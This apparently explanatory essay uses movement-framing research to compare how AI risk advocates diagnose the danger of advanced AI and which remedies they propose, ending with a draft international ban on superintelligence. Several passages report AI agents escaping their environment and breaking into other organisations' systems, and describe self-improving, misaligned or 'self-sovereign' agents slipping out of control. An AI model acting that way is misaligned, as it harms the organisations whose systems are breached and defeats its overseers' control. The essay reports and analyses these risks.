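# How AI Risk Advocates Agree on the Danger and Divide over the Remedy

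## What movement research means by a diagnosis and a remedy

AI risk advocates are people and organisations who publicly argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe and ask others to act on the warning, but they do not all ask for the same action. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher who has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Dario Amodei has also repeatedly warned that advanced AI could end in disaster. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which trains some of the most capable AI models in the world. Both consider the danger grave, but the ban Yudkowsky wants would force Anthropic to give up much of its business.

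People who see the same danger can want very different things, and their differences may affect their chances of getting any of them. Since the 1980s, sociologists have asked campaigners against nuclear weapons, against the death penalty and for many other causes about versions of this problem. The vocabulary they use is worth learning because everyday phrases like "the problem" and "the message" combine things that are separate in practice.

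The central term is *frame*, which the sociologist Erving Goffman popularised in 1974. He used it for a scheme of interpretation with which people recognise and label what is going on around them. In the 1980s David Snow, Robert Benford and colleagues applied the idea to social movements. In their view, activists have to persuade people that a situation is a problem, that it has a cause and that somebody could change it, while opponents, journalists and governments offer other interpretations of the same facts. The idea spread quickly. In *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, Benford and Snow (2000) counted one entry linking frames to movements in an index of sociological research for 1986, and 43 for 1998.

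### The three framing tasks

In a 1988 article, the two sociologists divided framing into three tasks. Diagnostic framing explains what the problem is, what causes it and who is to blame. Prognostic framing sets out what should be done and by whom. Motivational framing gives people reasons to act themselves rather than only agree. *What strikes the responsive chord* (Ketelaars 2016) turns the first two into questions: what is the problem, who is to blame, and what should be done? A peace campaigner in 1983 might have said that nuclear war threatened everyone and arms manufacturers kept the arms race going (diagnosis), that both superpowers should freeze their arsenals (prognosis), and that parents owed it to their children to march (motivation).

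"Prognostic" is a confusing word, especially around AI, where people make forecasts all the time. A prognosis in this sense is a proposal, so "remedy" is a better word. "Governments should ban superintelligence" is a remedy, while a belief that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 belongs to the diagnosis, if it belongs anywhere in the scheme. Oliver and Johnston point out in *What a Good Idea! Ideologies and Frames in Social Movement Research* that Snow and Benford took their three parts from a 1973 textbook by John Wilson. Wilson's "prognosis" covered both what people should do and what would follow if they did it. The second meaning is still useful because many disputes about remedies are really about what a remedy would lead to.

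Motivational framing can discourage the people it is meant to motivate. Benford (1993), in *You Could Be the 100th Monkey*, used a four-year field study of the nuclear disarmament movement to examine the reasons activists gave one another for taking part. There were four kinds: how severe the threat was, how urgent it was, how effective action would be, and whether acting was right. Activists who emphasized severity and urgency came to feel less able to change anything. They compensated by appealing to duty, arguing that people should act whether or not they were likely to succeed. Anyone who warns that humanity may have only a few years left faces the same difficulty more acutely.

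### Agreeing on the problem without agreeing on the blame

A diagnosis judges that something is badly wrong and assigns cause or blame for it, a step called attribution. Benford and Snow write that people who agree on the nature of a problem do not automatically agree on its source, and that fights over whom or what to blame break out both between organisations and within them.

Their example is the disarmament movement of the 1980s. Everybody in it feared nuclear war, but when asked for the most important cause of the threat, peace groups variously named a general decline in morality, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated system of rival states, the United States, the Soviet Union, or both countries. These different diagnoses would probably lead to different actions. A group that blamed the defence industry had a target at home. A group that blamed Moscow could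 hardly be content with American disarmament, and one that blamed moral decline had no obvious reason to seek a treaty.

Individuals can also be confused about whom to blame. Benford and Snow cite a comparison of farmers' protests in the Netherlands and Spain, in which many farmers did not know whom to hold responsible for their troubles. Farmers in the Netherlands thought the European Union was at fault, yet they were angry with their own national government or with politics as a whole. So campaigners who convince people of a problem still have to show them whom to pressure.

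The same gap exists with AI. Someone who accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe may blame the companies, the competition between them, the competition between the United States and China, or the absence of law. They may also blame nobody in particular and think the trouble is how hard it is to make a machine reliably pursue what its makers intend, a problem researchers call alignment.

### Frame disputes in Austin

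In another 1993 article, Benford examined these quarrels, which he called frame disputes, meaning disagreements within a movement over the diagnosis, the remedy or how to present them. He drew on his fieldwork among various local groups campaigning against nuclear weapons in Austin, Texas, and sorted their disputes by what the parties were arguing about.

In a diagnostic dispute, activists disagree about what is wrong or why. *The Role of Ideas*, a textbook chapter on movements, describes organisations in the Austin case that disagreed over whether to go after the underlying causes of the arms race, such as the power of the weapons industry, or the particular policies and politicians that fuelled it. In a prognostic dispute, activists disagree about what should happen instead. In a resonance dispute, they may share the same picture of the world and the same plan, but disagree about how to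 present them so that the most people will join.

The three types are harder to separate in practice than on paper, because a choice about presentation can alter the remedy. The same textbook chapter describes a California ballot measure that originally called for a freeze on nuclear weapons and for moving the money saved to "meet human needs". Polls showed it losing, so the organisers cut it back to the weapons freeze alone, and it passed. A campaigner who had joined for the sake of the human needs might well have seen this as a change of demand, not just of wording.

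Oliver and Johnston observe that most of the Austin disputes were part of an ongoing battle among moderates, liberals and leftist radicals, and they use this to criticise Benford's sorting. If the same factions keep fighting, then their quarrels over causes, plans and presentation have more in common than the labels suggest, because each faction argues from its own theory of how society works. An activist who thinks the arms race is a mistake by particular leaders will disagree at every stage with one who thinks it is a product of capitalism, and one can predict the later disagreements from the first. This seems right as far as it goes. In AI, too, a public row over a slogan or a bill may come from an older disagreement, for instance about whether governments can be trusted with the technology at all.

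Benford found that frame disputes both harmed and helped the Austin movement. They ran all through it and shaped its structure, the relations between its organisations and its members' sense of who they were. Benford and Snow list similar findings from the American labour movement, a Black feminist collective and the Ku Klux Klan of the 1920s. These findings are not enough to assume that a divided movement is failing or that disagreement is healthy, since a study of one city's peace groups over a few years cannot show which effect will be larger elsewhere.

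### Two wings against the death penalty

The closest historical parallel to the split among AI risk advocates may be the American movement against the death penalty. *Against Capital Punishment* (Haines, 1996) follows that movement from 1972 to 1994 through interviews with its leaders and the records of its main organisations. Its members all opposed executions, but over time they formed two wings. Abolitionists worked to end capital punishment as an institution, while litigators, the lawyers who represented condemned prisoners, worked to save their clients' lives "one by one rather than as a class". The wings differed in their techniques and proposals, but they kept dealing with each other because each recognised that it needed the other.

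The movement had not always been divided this way. In the 1960s and 1970s, litigators themselves coordinated challenges to the death penalty as such. According to the chapter *The Reemergence of Political Abolitionism*, legal setbacks from 1983 onwards left litigators fighting for individual lives, while activists took the broader attack to legislatures and the public, with arguments about wrongful convictions, cost, and the execution of juveniles. This could have happened without anyone changing their mind about what was wrong with the death penalty. People choose remedies partly by judging which ones are achievable, and two advocates with identical fears can judge that differently.

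Safety researchers at AI companies are paid by the firms building the technology, so campaigners for an AI ban may well count them among the causes of the danger. A dispute over the remedy can then turn into one over blame, in which campaigners accuse their former allies. The anti-death-penalty movement has a similar division between abolitionists and litigators, who save what they can from within a system they did not choose. But its defence lawyers do not work for the prison, and the movement seems to have avoided this dispute over blame.

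### Does the diagnosis pick the remedy?

From studies like these Benford and Snow drew two generalisations, and AI risk advocates are a good test of both.

- A diagnosis tends to narrow the remedies that seem reasonable. Once a group has settled what the problem is and what causes it, some solutions look sensible and others look beside the point.
- The remedy is one of the main ways in which organisations in the same movement differ from one another.

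Benford and Snow hedged the claim about narrowing, calling it an empirical question and citing three studies in its favour. They stated the claim about differing remedies more firmly, using the death penalty as the example.

If a diagnosis alone determined the remedy, organisations that shared a diagnosis would also share a remedy. Advocates who favour different remedies may agree on the problem but disagree about what is to blame, and choose their remedies accordingly. In that case, close questioning would show that a campaigner for a ban and a safety researcher at Anthropic disagree about what causes the danger. Alternatively, a diagnosis may rule out only a few remedies, and the choice among the rest may depend on a judgement about what is politically possible, a person's skills, an employer or a donor. In that case, there should be people who agree on both the problem and the blame but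 still favour different remedies.

A correlation between people's diagnoses and their remedies would not show which came first. Someone who already works at an AI company has a reason to favour a diagnosis that makes careful companies part of the answer, and someone who runs a protest group has a reason to favour one that doesn't. People on all sides probably reason from diagnosis to remedy less than is usually assumed.

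Opponents also shape remedies. Organisations expect rivals, journalists and officials to criticise their proposals, and this can lead them to state a plan more fully or more mildly than they otherwise would. Students in the Chinese democracy movement of 1989 expected the state to call them counterrevolutionary, so they made reformist demands and chose tactics that fitted traditional ideas of devotion and self-sacrifice. An advocate who asked for AI regulation while privately wanting a ban would be doing something similar, and it would be hard to tell from the public record alone.

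### What the critics of framing research say

Some of the sharpest criticism came from within the field. In *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective*, Benford (1997) complained that his colleagues had mostly been naming frames. His incomplete list of those frames fills most of a page and includes a "killer drunk" frame and a "feuding neighbors" frame. Each may have been useful in its own study, but together they showed little about how people make frames, fight over them or abandon them.

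The more serious charge is circularity. Benford wrote that researchers tend to start with a movement that has mobilised people, look back at what its activists were saying, and credit the words with the success. They seldom examine movements whose words failed to mobilise people, so they cannot tell whether the framing had any effect. A few later studies did better, including a comparison of fifteen organisations of homeless people, but the temptation remains, and it is common in AI policy. If a legislature passes a law resembling a group's proposal, the resemblance is weak evidence that the group's arguments produced the law.

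He also saw a bias towards leaders, because scholars interview prominent activists, read newspapers and collect leaflets, and so learn what leaders think. This applies fairly strongly to AI, where the record consists largely of essays, open letters and interviews by a few dozen well-known people. It is much harder to find out what the people who sign letters, donate or attend protests think about blame and remedy.

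Oliver and Johnston raise a different objection. In their view, the language of framing makes activists sound like marketers who package an idea for an audience without changing its beliefs, and it leaves out the slow learning and arguing by which people come to hold a whole theory of society. It also leaves out interests. The older study of ideology always asked how people's ideas related to their material circumstances, a question that students of frames had largely dropped. Snow and Benford, in *Clarifying the Relationship between Framing and Ideology*, replied that they had never proposed to drop ideology, that activists draw on existing ideologies and are limited by them, and that framing is thoroughly contested and political. Their reply answers much of the complaint about ideas but almost none of the complaint about material interests.

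Benford and Snow's own review includes evidence that money matters. It describes Steve Valocchi's study of the American civil rights movement, in which the integrationist "rights" frame won out over its competitors. Valocchi attributed this to who controlled the important sources of funding, which organisation could win favour with political elites, and which organisations those elites actively repressed, rather than to cultural appeal. Hardnack (2019) likewise wants to study framing together with the balance of forces in an economy, and adds that frame disputes are often aimed more at a movement's own allies and potential supporters than at its enemies. Both observations fit AI risk well. A small number of donors have paid for much of the field, some of its most prominent voices run companies with enormous revenues, and much of the argument is among its own members. This doesn't show that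 anyone's stated reasons are insincere, but an explanation of the split that mentions only those reasons is incomplete.

### Who the advocates are, and whether they are a movement

The public argument about AI is much wider than the argument among AI risk advocates. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, presents it as a debate among a range of competing voices instead of a clash between two sides. Some of those voices, including critics whose concern is the harm AI does now, do not hold that it threatens a catastrophe. The main groups that do are these:

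- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky co-founded, did technical research for most of its history and now campaigns for an international halt on the way to superintelligence.
- PauseAI, a volunteer network that began in the Netherlands in 2023, protests and lobbies for an open-ended global pause, meaning a halt in every country to the training of more capable models.
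- ControlAI, a campaign group in London, asks legislators to prohibit superintelligence.
- The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, organised a 2023 open letter asking all AI laboratories for a temporary pause of six months.
- The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, combines technical research with public statements and support for regulation.
- Research organisations such as Redwood Research and METR, both in Berkeley, develop ways of testing and controlling dangerous models and mostly leave campaigning to others.
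- Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work on neural networks made today's AI possible, warn about it in their own names.
- Leaders and safety staff at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, warn of the danger while building the systems.
- Coefficient Giving, the American grant-maker that went by the name Open Philanthropy until 2025, has paid for a large share of the field's research and some of its advocacy.

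PauseAI is plainly part of a social movement, with members, demands, opponents and placards. A foundation officer reading grant applications or an engineer testing models at Google DeepMind looks much less like an activist, and some would dislike being called one. Oliver and Johnston, borrowing from the political scientist Thomas Rochon, distinguish movements, which carry ideas to a wider public, from "critical communities", the small networks of intellectuals who first work the ideas out. For most of its history, AI risk was the concern of a critical community based in a few research institutes and online forums. The groups that protest and lobby legislators came late, and the older community still exists alongside them.

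The vocabulary of framing can be used to study people whether or not they campaign. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) applied it to people who work in AI. They interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. The professionals had difficulty assigning responsibility for what AI does to society, and one of their three main debates was whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. Blame and remedy therefore divide the profession as well as its critics. Movement scholars' expectations about recruiting and keeping members may not apply to AI risk advocates, because many of them want to convince a minister or a chief executive rather than recruit anyone, and some are chief executives themselves.

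Oliver and Johnston suggest, as a rough test, that groups with the same values but different theories of society are branches of one movement, as the religious and secular wings of the civil rights movement were. Yudkowsky and Amodei belong to the same movement by that test, since both want humanity to survive the arrival of very powerful AI and differ over how the world works. Many of Yudkowsky's supporters would reject this classification because they count Anthropic among the causes of the danger.

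## How far AI risk advocates share a diagnosis

When AI risk advocates explain what is wrong, they usually make four claims:

- AI may soon exceed human abilities at most mental work.
- The companies that make it cannot yet ensure that it does what they intend.
- Competition pushes those companies to go too fast.
- The result could be a catastrophe.

People can accept some of these and reject the rest. An economist might expect AI to outdo people at office work and see no danger in that, and a security engineer might distrust every existing model but doubt that much better ones are coming. The wording is also vague, since "soon" fits almost any date and "could" fits almost any probability. Even specialists have had to ask one another what they think, because many opinions in the field had not been written down. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts about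 which views were consensus and which were fringe.

The nearest thing to a joint statement is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter signed by 1,386 employees of frontier developers. They write that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Their only statement about catastrophe is that a good outcome is "not guaranteed". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorses the letter and points out that this vagueness let people sign without taking a particular view of the danger. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders accept the claims about speed, control and competition, but poor evidence of how bad they think the outcome could be.

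### Who accepts each claim

Most experts outside the safety field think AI will probably overtake human professionals, but they expect it fairly late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, surveyed in April and May. Artificial general intelligence here meant a commercial system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median estimate of the date, if that happened, was 2050.

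Leaders of the safety field expect it much sooner. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a small summit on existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-run future, gave a median date of 2033 for machines able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Their date is 17 years earlier, even though their test is in one way harder because it includes physical work. AI's software ability has been rising quickly by the panel's own measure. When the spring survey opened, the best model could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR estimated one model's figure at 3.1 hours. A software benchmark covers only a small part of office work, but progress this fast is some reason to suspect that 2050 is too late.

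The claim about control became harder to dispute during 2026. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) describes several incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems. In one, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its development work (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

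Researchers worry about these failures partly because of two linked future risks that Fortune (2026) describes. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing and training their successors. The other is misalignment, in which a system's goals differ from what its developers intended, perhaps without anyone noticing until the system has more autonomy. If both happened together, a fault in one generation could pass to the next faster than people could find it. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed the employees' letter as Xerxes wrote that developers can test whether an AI behaves well, but cannot yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

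The claim that competition encourages risk-taking is perhaps the least contested. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, another signatory, wrote that competitive pressure rewards whichever company or country will move fastest and accept the most risk. Critics who reject most of the rest of the diagnosis agree on this, as the comparison of the two camps below shows. Unease about the pace of development is also widespread. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. However, a researcher could want that because of job losses or fraud, so the result does not measure belief in a catastrophe.

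Researchers' answers about catastrophe depend heavily on the question asked. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI would bring about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) objects that such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hide how uncertain and varied their views are. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies to critics that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method.

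O'Donovan and colleagues ran a survey in June and July 2024. They emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, a response rate of under 8%. They asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of researchers named existential risk and 4.0% named alignment and control, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation. In the same survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

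The two results are compatible, because one question was about probability and the other about priority. Still, anyone who firmly believed in a 5% chance of human extinction would probably rank it as their top worry, so many of the researchers who answered 5% may have meant something closer to "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". In 2023 and 2024, the typical AI researcher seems to have accepted the claim about catastrophe only in its weakest form. Neither survey can show how far the incidents of 2026 have changed that.

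### How likely a catastrophe is

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the employees' letter hid an enormous disagreement. In comments that Mowshowitz reprints, he wrote that experts are divided over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He added that engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge would close it at once.

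Several safety researchers at frontier developers fall in the lower range. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic sees a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade, according to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. At the other end, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists an estimate of 99.9% from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety. Very high estimates are a minority view even among people who work on AI risk. Of the 59 summit attendees, nine put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 70% or more, and the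 middle half of estimates ranged from 14% to 50%.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
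| 59 safety leaders, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, before it began | Almost the same question as the AI researchers | between 40% and 60% |

The panel's figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Unlike the other three questions, they would not include a takeover in which few people died. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who quote a probability of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. One summit attendee put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, and doubted that such a future would necessarily be bad.

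Selection also affects survey results, because people who go to an evening event about AI risk, or whom organisers invite to a summit on it, mostly believe in the danger already. The form of the question affects them too. In 2023, people estimating the odds of human extinction by 2100 gave a median of 5% when they answered in percentages, and a figure about 750,000 times smaller when they answered in the form "1 in X". A difference between 5% and 10% may therefore mean little. But the gap between 10% and 90% also appears in what people like Soares and Hubinger write, and survey design is unlikely to explain it.

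### How hard alignment is, and how soon the danger arrives

Much of the spread in probabilities comes from disagreement about how hard alignment is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that estimates are highly sensitive to assumptions about this difficulty and about how institutions respond. Everyone who accepts the second claim on the list agrees that the problem is unsolved, but that could mean it needs a few more years of engineering or that nobody has any idea how to start. The summit attendees split roughly this way. Some thought that alignment could be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour in recent models. Others held that current models are already meaningfully misaligned, and that the same faults in a more capable model would be existentially dangerous.

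Soares is firmly among the pessimists. The employees' letter lists "security measures" and stronger oversight among the things society may need time to develop. He objected that these make the problem sound solvable with normal techniques, when in his view no human security measure would contain a self-improving superintelligence. Most of the signatories presumably disagree, or at least hope he is wrong.

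Another disagreement is about institutions. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected that, even if AI became dangerous, smaller disasters would force governments to adopt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

Advocates also disagree about timing, somewhat independently of how likely they think catastrophe is. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who has worked on alignment for more than a decade, now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Later in September, several prominent AI scientists warned that the world was not ready for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI quickly improves itself (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). Anyone who expects AGI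 around 2050 would find this warning premature, even if they feared the same outcome. Among the summit attendees, those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher odds of catastrophe, but the correlation between expected date and probability was weak (−0.25).

### Which catastrophe comes first

AI could cause disaster if its makers lose control of it, if criminals or armies misuse it, or if a small group uses an obedient AI to seize power. The employees' letter covers only loss of control in any detail. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Axios quotes him as calling a real loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act".

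The summit attendees disagreed about priorities. Asked where the field should put more or fewer resources, 43 of the 59 wanted more for preventing people from using AI to take over, for instance by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. They leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI. Almost all of that lean came from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it earlier wanted more. The question was about changes to current resources, so some may have answered "less" because alignment already receives a large share. One attendee also complained that the organisers had invited people with broadly similar views and given them essays that promoted the threat of human takeover. With those caveats, the result suggests that a substantial part of the field no longer treats loss of control as the whole problem.

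Other experts also give some weight to power and misuse. If AI progress is rapid, the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel sees a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. The panel most often guessed that a smaller AI disaster, one with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, would come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, about as many researchers named power concentration as their greatest worry (3.9%) as named alignment and control.

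### Whom to blame

Benford and Snow found that people who agree about a problem often disagree about its source, and AI risk advocates differ most openly on this point. Some blame particular companies. The Future of Life Institute titled a November 2026 statement *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*. That September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and blamed both it and OpenAI, where he had worked before. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes him as saying, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

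The signatories of the employees' letter, who include Anthropic's chief executive, blame competition. They argue that no company can slow down alone, so none is especially at fault. This may well be true, but it is also a convenient belief for anyone who works at one of these companies. Coxon argues that the companies have a choice and are choosing to gamble. Both sides agree that the companies are racing, but they disagree about whether the companies could stop.

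A third answer is to blame the rival country. This is most common among people who oppose a slowdown, most of whom are not AI risk advocates. In September the US Treasury said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," and Donald Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix records. The employees' letter mentions competition between countries without blaming any of them.

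Soares objects to building superintelligence at all. He compares AI to an explosive that would wipe out humanity unless people handled it with extreme caution, and on that view a more responsible company would hardly help. This kind of blame can extend to the advocates' own past. Justen observes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Yudkowsky, the man most responsible for warning the world about extinction by AI, also helped to launch Google DeepMind.

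### Critics who put present harms first

Schneier's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* separates people who fear far-future risks from people alarmed by the current effects of chatbots and deepfakes. The second group made its case most clearly in March 2023, in a reply to the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), wrote the reply with three co-authors of an earlier paper on the dangers of language models. They argued that the letter dwelt on imaginary future minds and ignored harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking data en masse, spreading synthetic media widely and concentrating power in a few hands. They blamed the people and firms that build and deploy the systems.

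Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace much of the quarrel between alignment and ethics researchers to a difference in belief. Alignment researchers generally think continued progress will eventually produce agents nobody can control, while ethics researchers consider this negligibly likely, if not impossible, in the foreseeable future. The two camps also differ in values, since ethics researchers prioritize the people who already carry the heaviest burdens. They differ over blame as well. Ethics researchers hold that developers have a great deal of power over what their technology does and should answer for it, while alignment researchers tend to see developers as partly trapped by geopolitics and market forces. On blame, people like Coxon now sound more like the ethics critics than like the signatories of the employees' letter.

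AI risk advocates and ethics critics both worry about competitive pressure and think that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously. But the ethics critics reject, or see no reason to accept, the claims about superhuman ability and catastrophe, and many think that believing these claims does harm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that a preoccupation with speculative scenarios draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

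AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that matched hand-made lists of safety and ethics terms and that a language model then judged relevant. They classed each paper and author as safety, ethics or mixed, depending on which list the matching terms came from, and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Of the co-authorship links, 83.1% joined authors of the same class, significantly more than when they shuffled the labels or the links at random. Only 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the connections between the fields. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of links between authors of the same class rose to 90.7%.

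The divide is less clean than the headline figure suggests, since 51% of those 4,564 authors had used terms from both lists. The study also measures topics and collaboration rather than beliefs, so a paper on protecting a model against hackers can count as safety research whatever its authors think about extinction. It shows that the two research communities are separate but doesn't explain why.

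### Accelerationists, who deny the danger

Marc Andreessen, the American venture capitalist, rejects the diagnosis. In a June 2023 essay, he argued that AI is code that people own and use, with no wants of its own, so fearing that it will decide to kill us is a category error. He warned that regulation could create a cartel of government-approved vendors, and wanted everyone to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). That October, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he went further and argued that slowing AI down causes deaths by delaying the cures and protections that AI would bring. He also listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among ideas hostile to progress.

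Accelerationists of this kind accept that AI will soon be extraordinarily powerful, and often say so more confidently than the safety researchers do. They deny that it will escape human control or that catastrophe is likely, and they believe competition is what makes AI good. Andreessen did acknowledge one grave danger in the June essay, that China would win.

### What counts as the same diagnosis

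From here on, two people share a diagnosis if both accept these four claims. The first is that AI that exceeds people at most mental work could arrive within a few decades. The second is that nobody yet has a reliable way to make such a system do what its makers intend. The third is that competition is driving AI development faster than the means of controlling it. The fourth is that the chance of human extinction, or of people permanently losing control of their future, is high enough to call for action now. They may still disagree about the probability, the date and how hard alignment is, though these differences can greatly affect what they want done.

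By this definition, Soares and Hubinger share a diagnosis, even though one may think a catastrophe is several times more likely than the other does. Most of the summit's attendees share it too. Gebru and Andreessen do not share it with them or with each other. A researcher who worries mainly about misinformation, but would put the chance of extinction at 5% if asked, does not share it either, unless she thinks that 5% is a reason to act. The hardest case is somebody who expects alignment to succeed but fears the dictator who will own the aligned AI. That person is also alarmed but does not share the diagnosis, because they do not make its claim about control.

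Benford and Snow include attributing blame in a full diagnosis, and by that stricter standard very few AI risk advocates agree. Coxon and the employees who signed the letter accept the same four claims, but he holds two of their employers responsible for the danger.

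## The remedies they propose

Advocates who accept the same four claims propose remedies ranging from a worldwide ban on large training runs to more money for laboratory research. Most of their proposals fall into eight kinds. Supporters of the first three want to slow AI development, but disagree about how much and on whose authority. The other five would mostly let companies set the pace.

### An international prohibition

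The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. PauseAI and ControlAI make similar proposals, but the institute's is the most detailed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would be the first members of its governing council, and each would keep its own means of checking on the other. Most other countries would probably follow the two leading AI powers, and the coalition could offer the rest access to AI infrastructure or threaten them with sanctions.

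The main limit is on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs no approval.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the maximum. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

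A limit on compute alone would weaken every year. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a lawful training run could match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months, and after five years it could match a model that would take 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train today. The draft therefore also prohibits research into better ways of training general AI, and research that would help people evade the checks. Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make the compute limit last.

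Enforcement depends mainly on AI chips, because they are expensive and few companies can make them. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use and inspections, while inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep the equivalent of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At roughly 10^15 useful operations per second per chip, a hidden cluster of 16 would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

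Checking the research ban would be harder. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments would interview them, encourage whistleblowers and gather intelligence. If a country refused to comply, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then take stronger steps to disrupt its project.

The prohibition has no end date and might last for decades. World leaders could lift it once alignment researchers had been solving problems for years and broadly agreed that their methods worked. Lifting it would also require good controls on misuse and a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

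Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo useful AI, cost industry and investors money, give up the American lead and expose some secrets to inspectors. They acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, but think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. Their compute thresholds are cautious guesses because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and a new method that needed far fewer chips could make the whole system ineffective. They also accept that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign. They suggest that countries begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and add the rest as political support grows.

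### A slowdown by agreement with China

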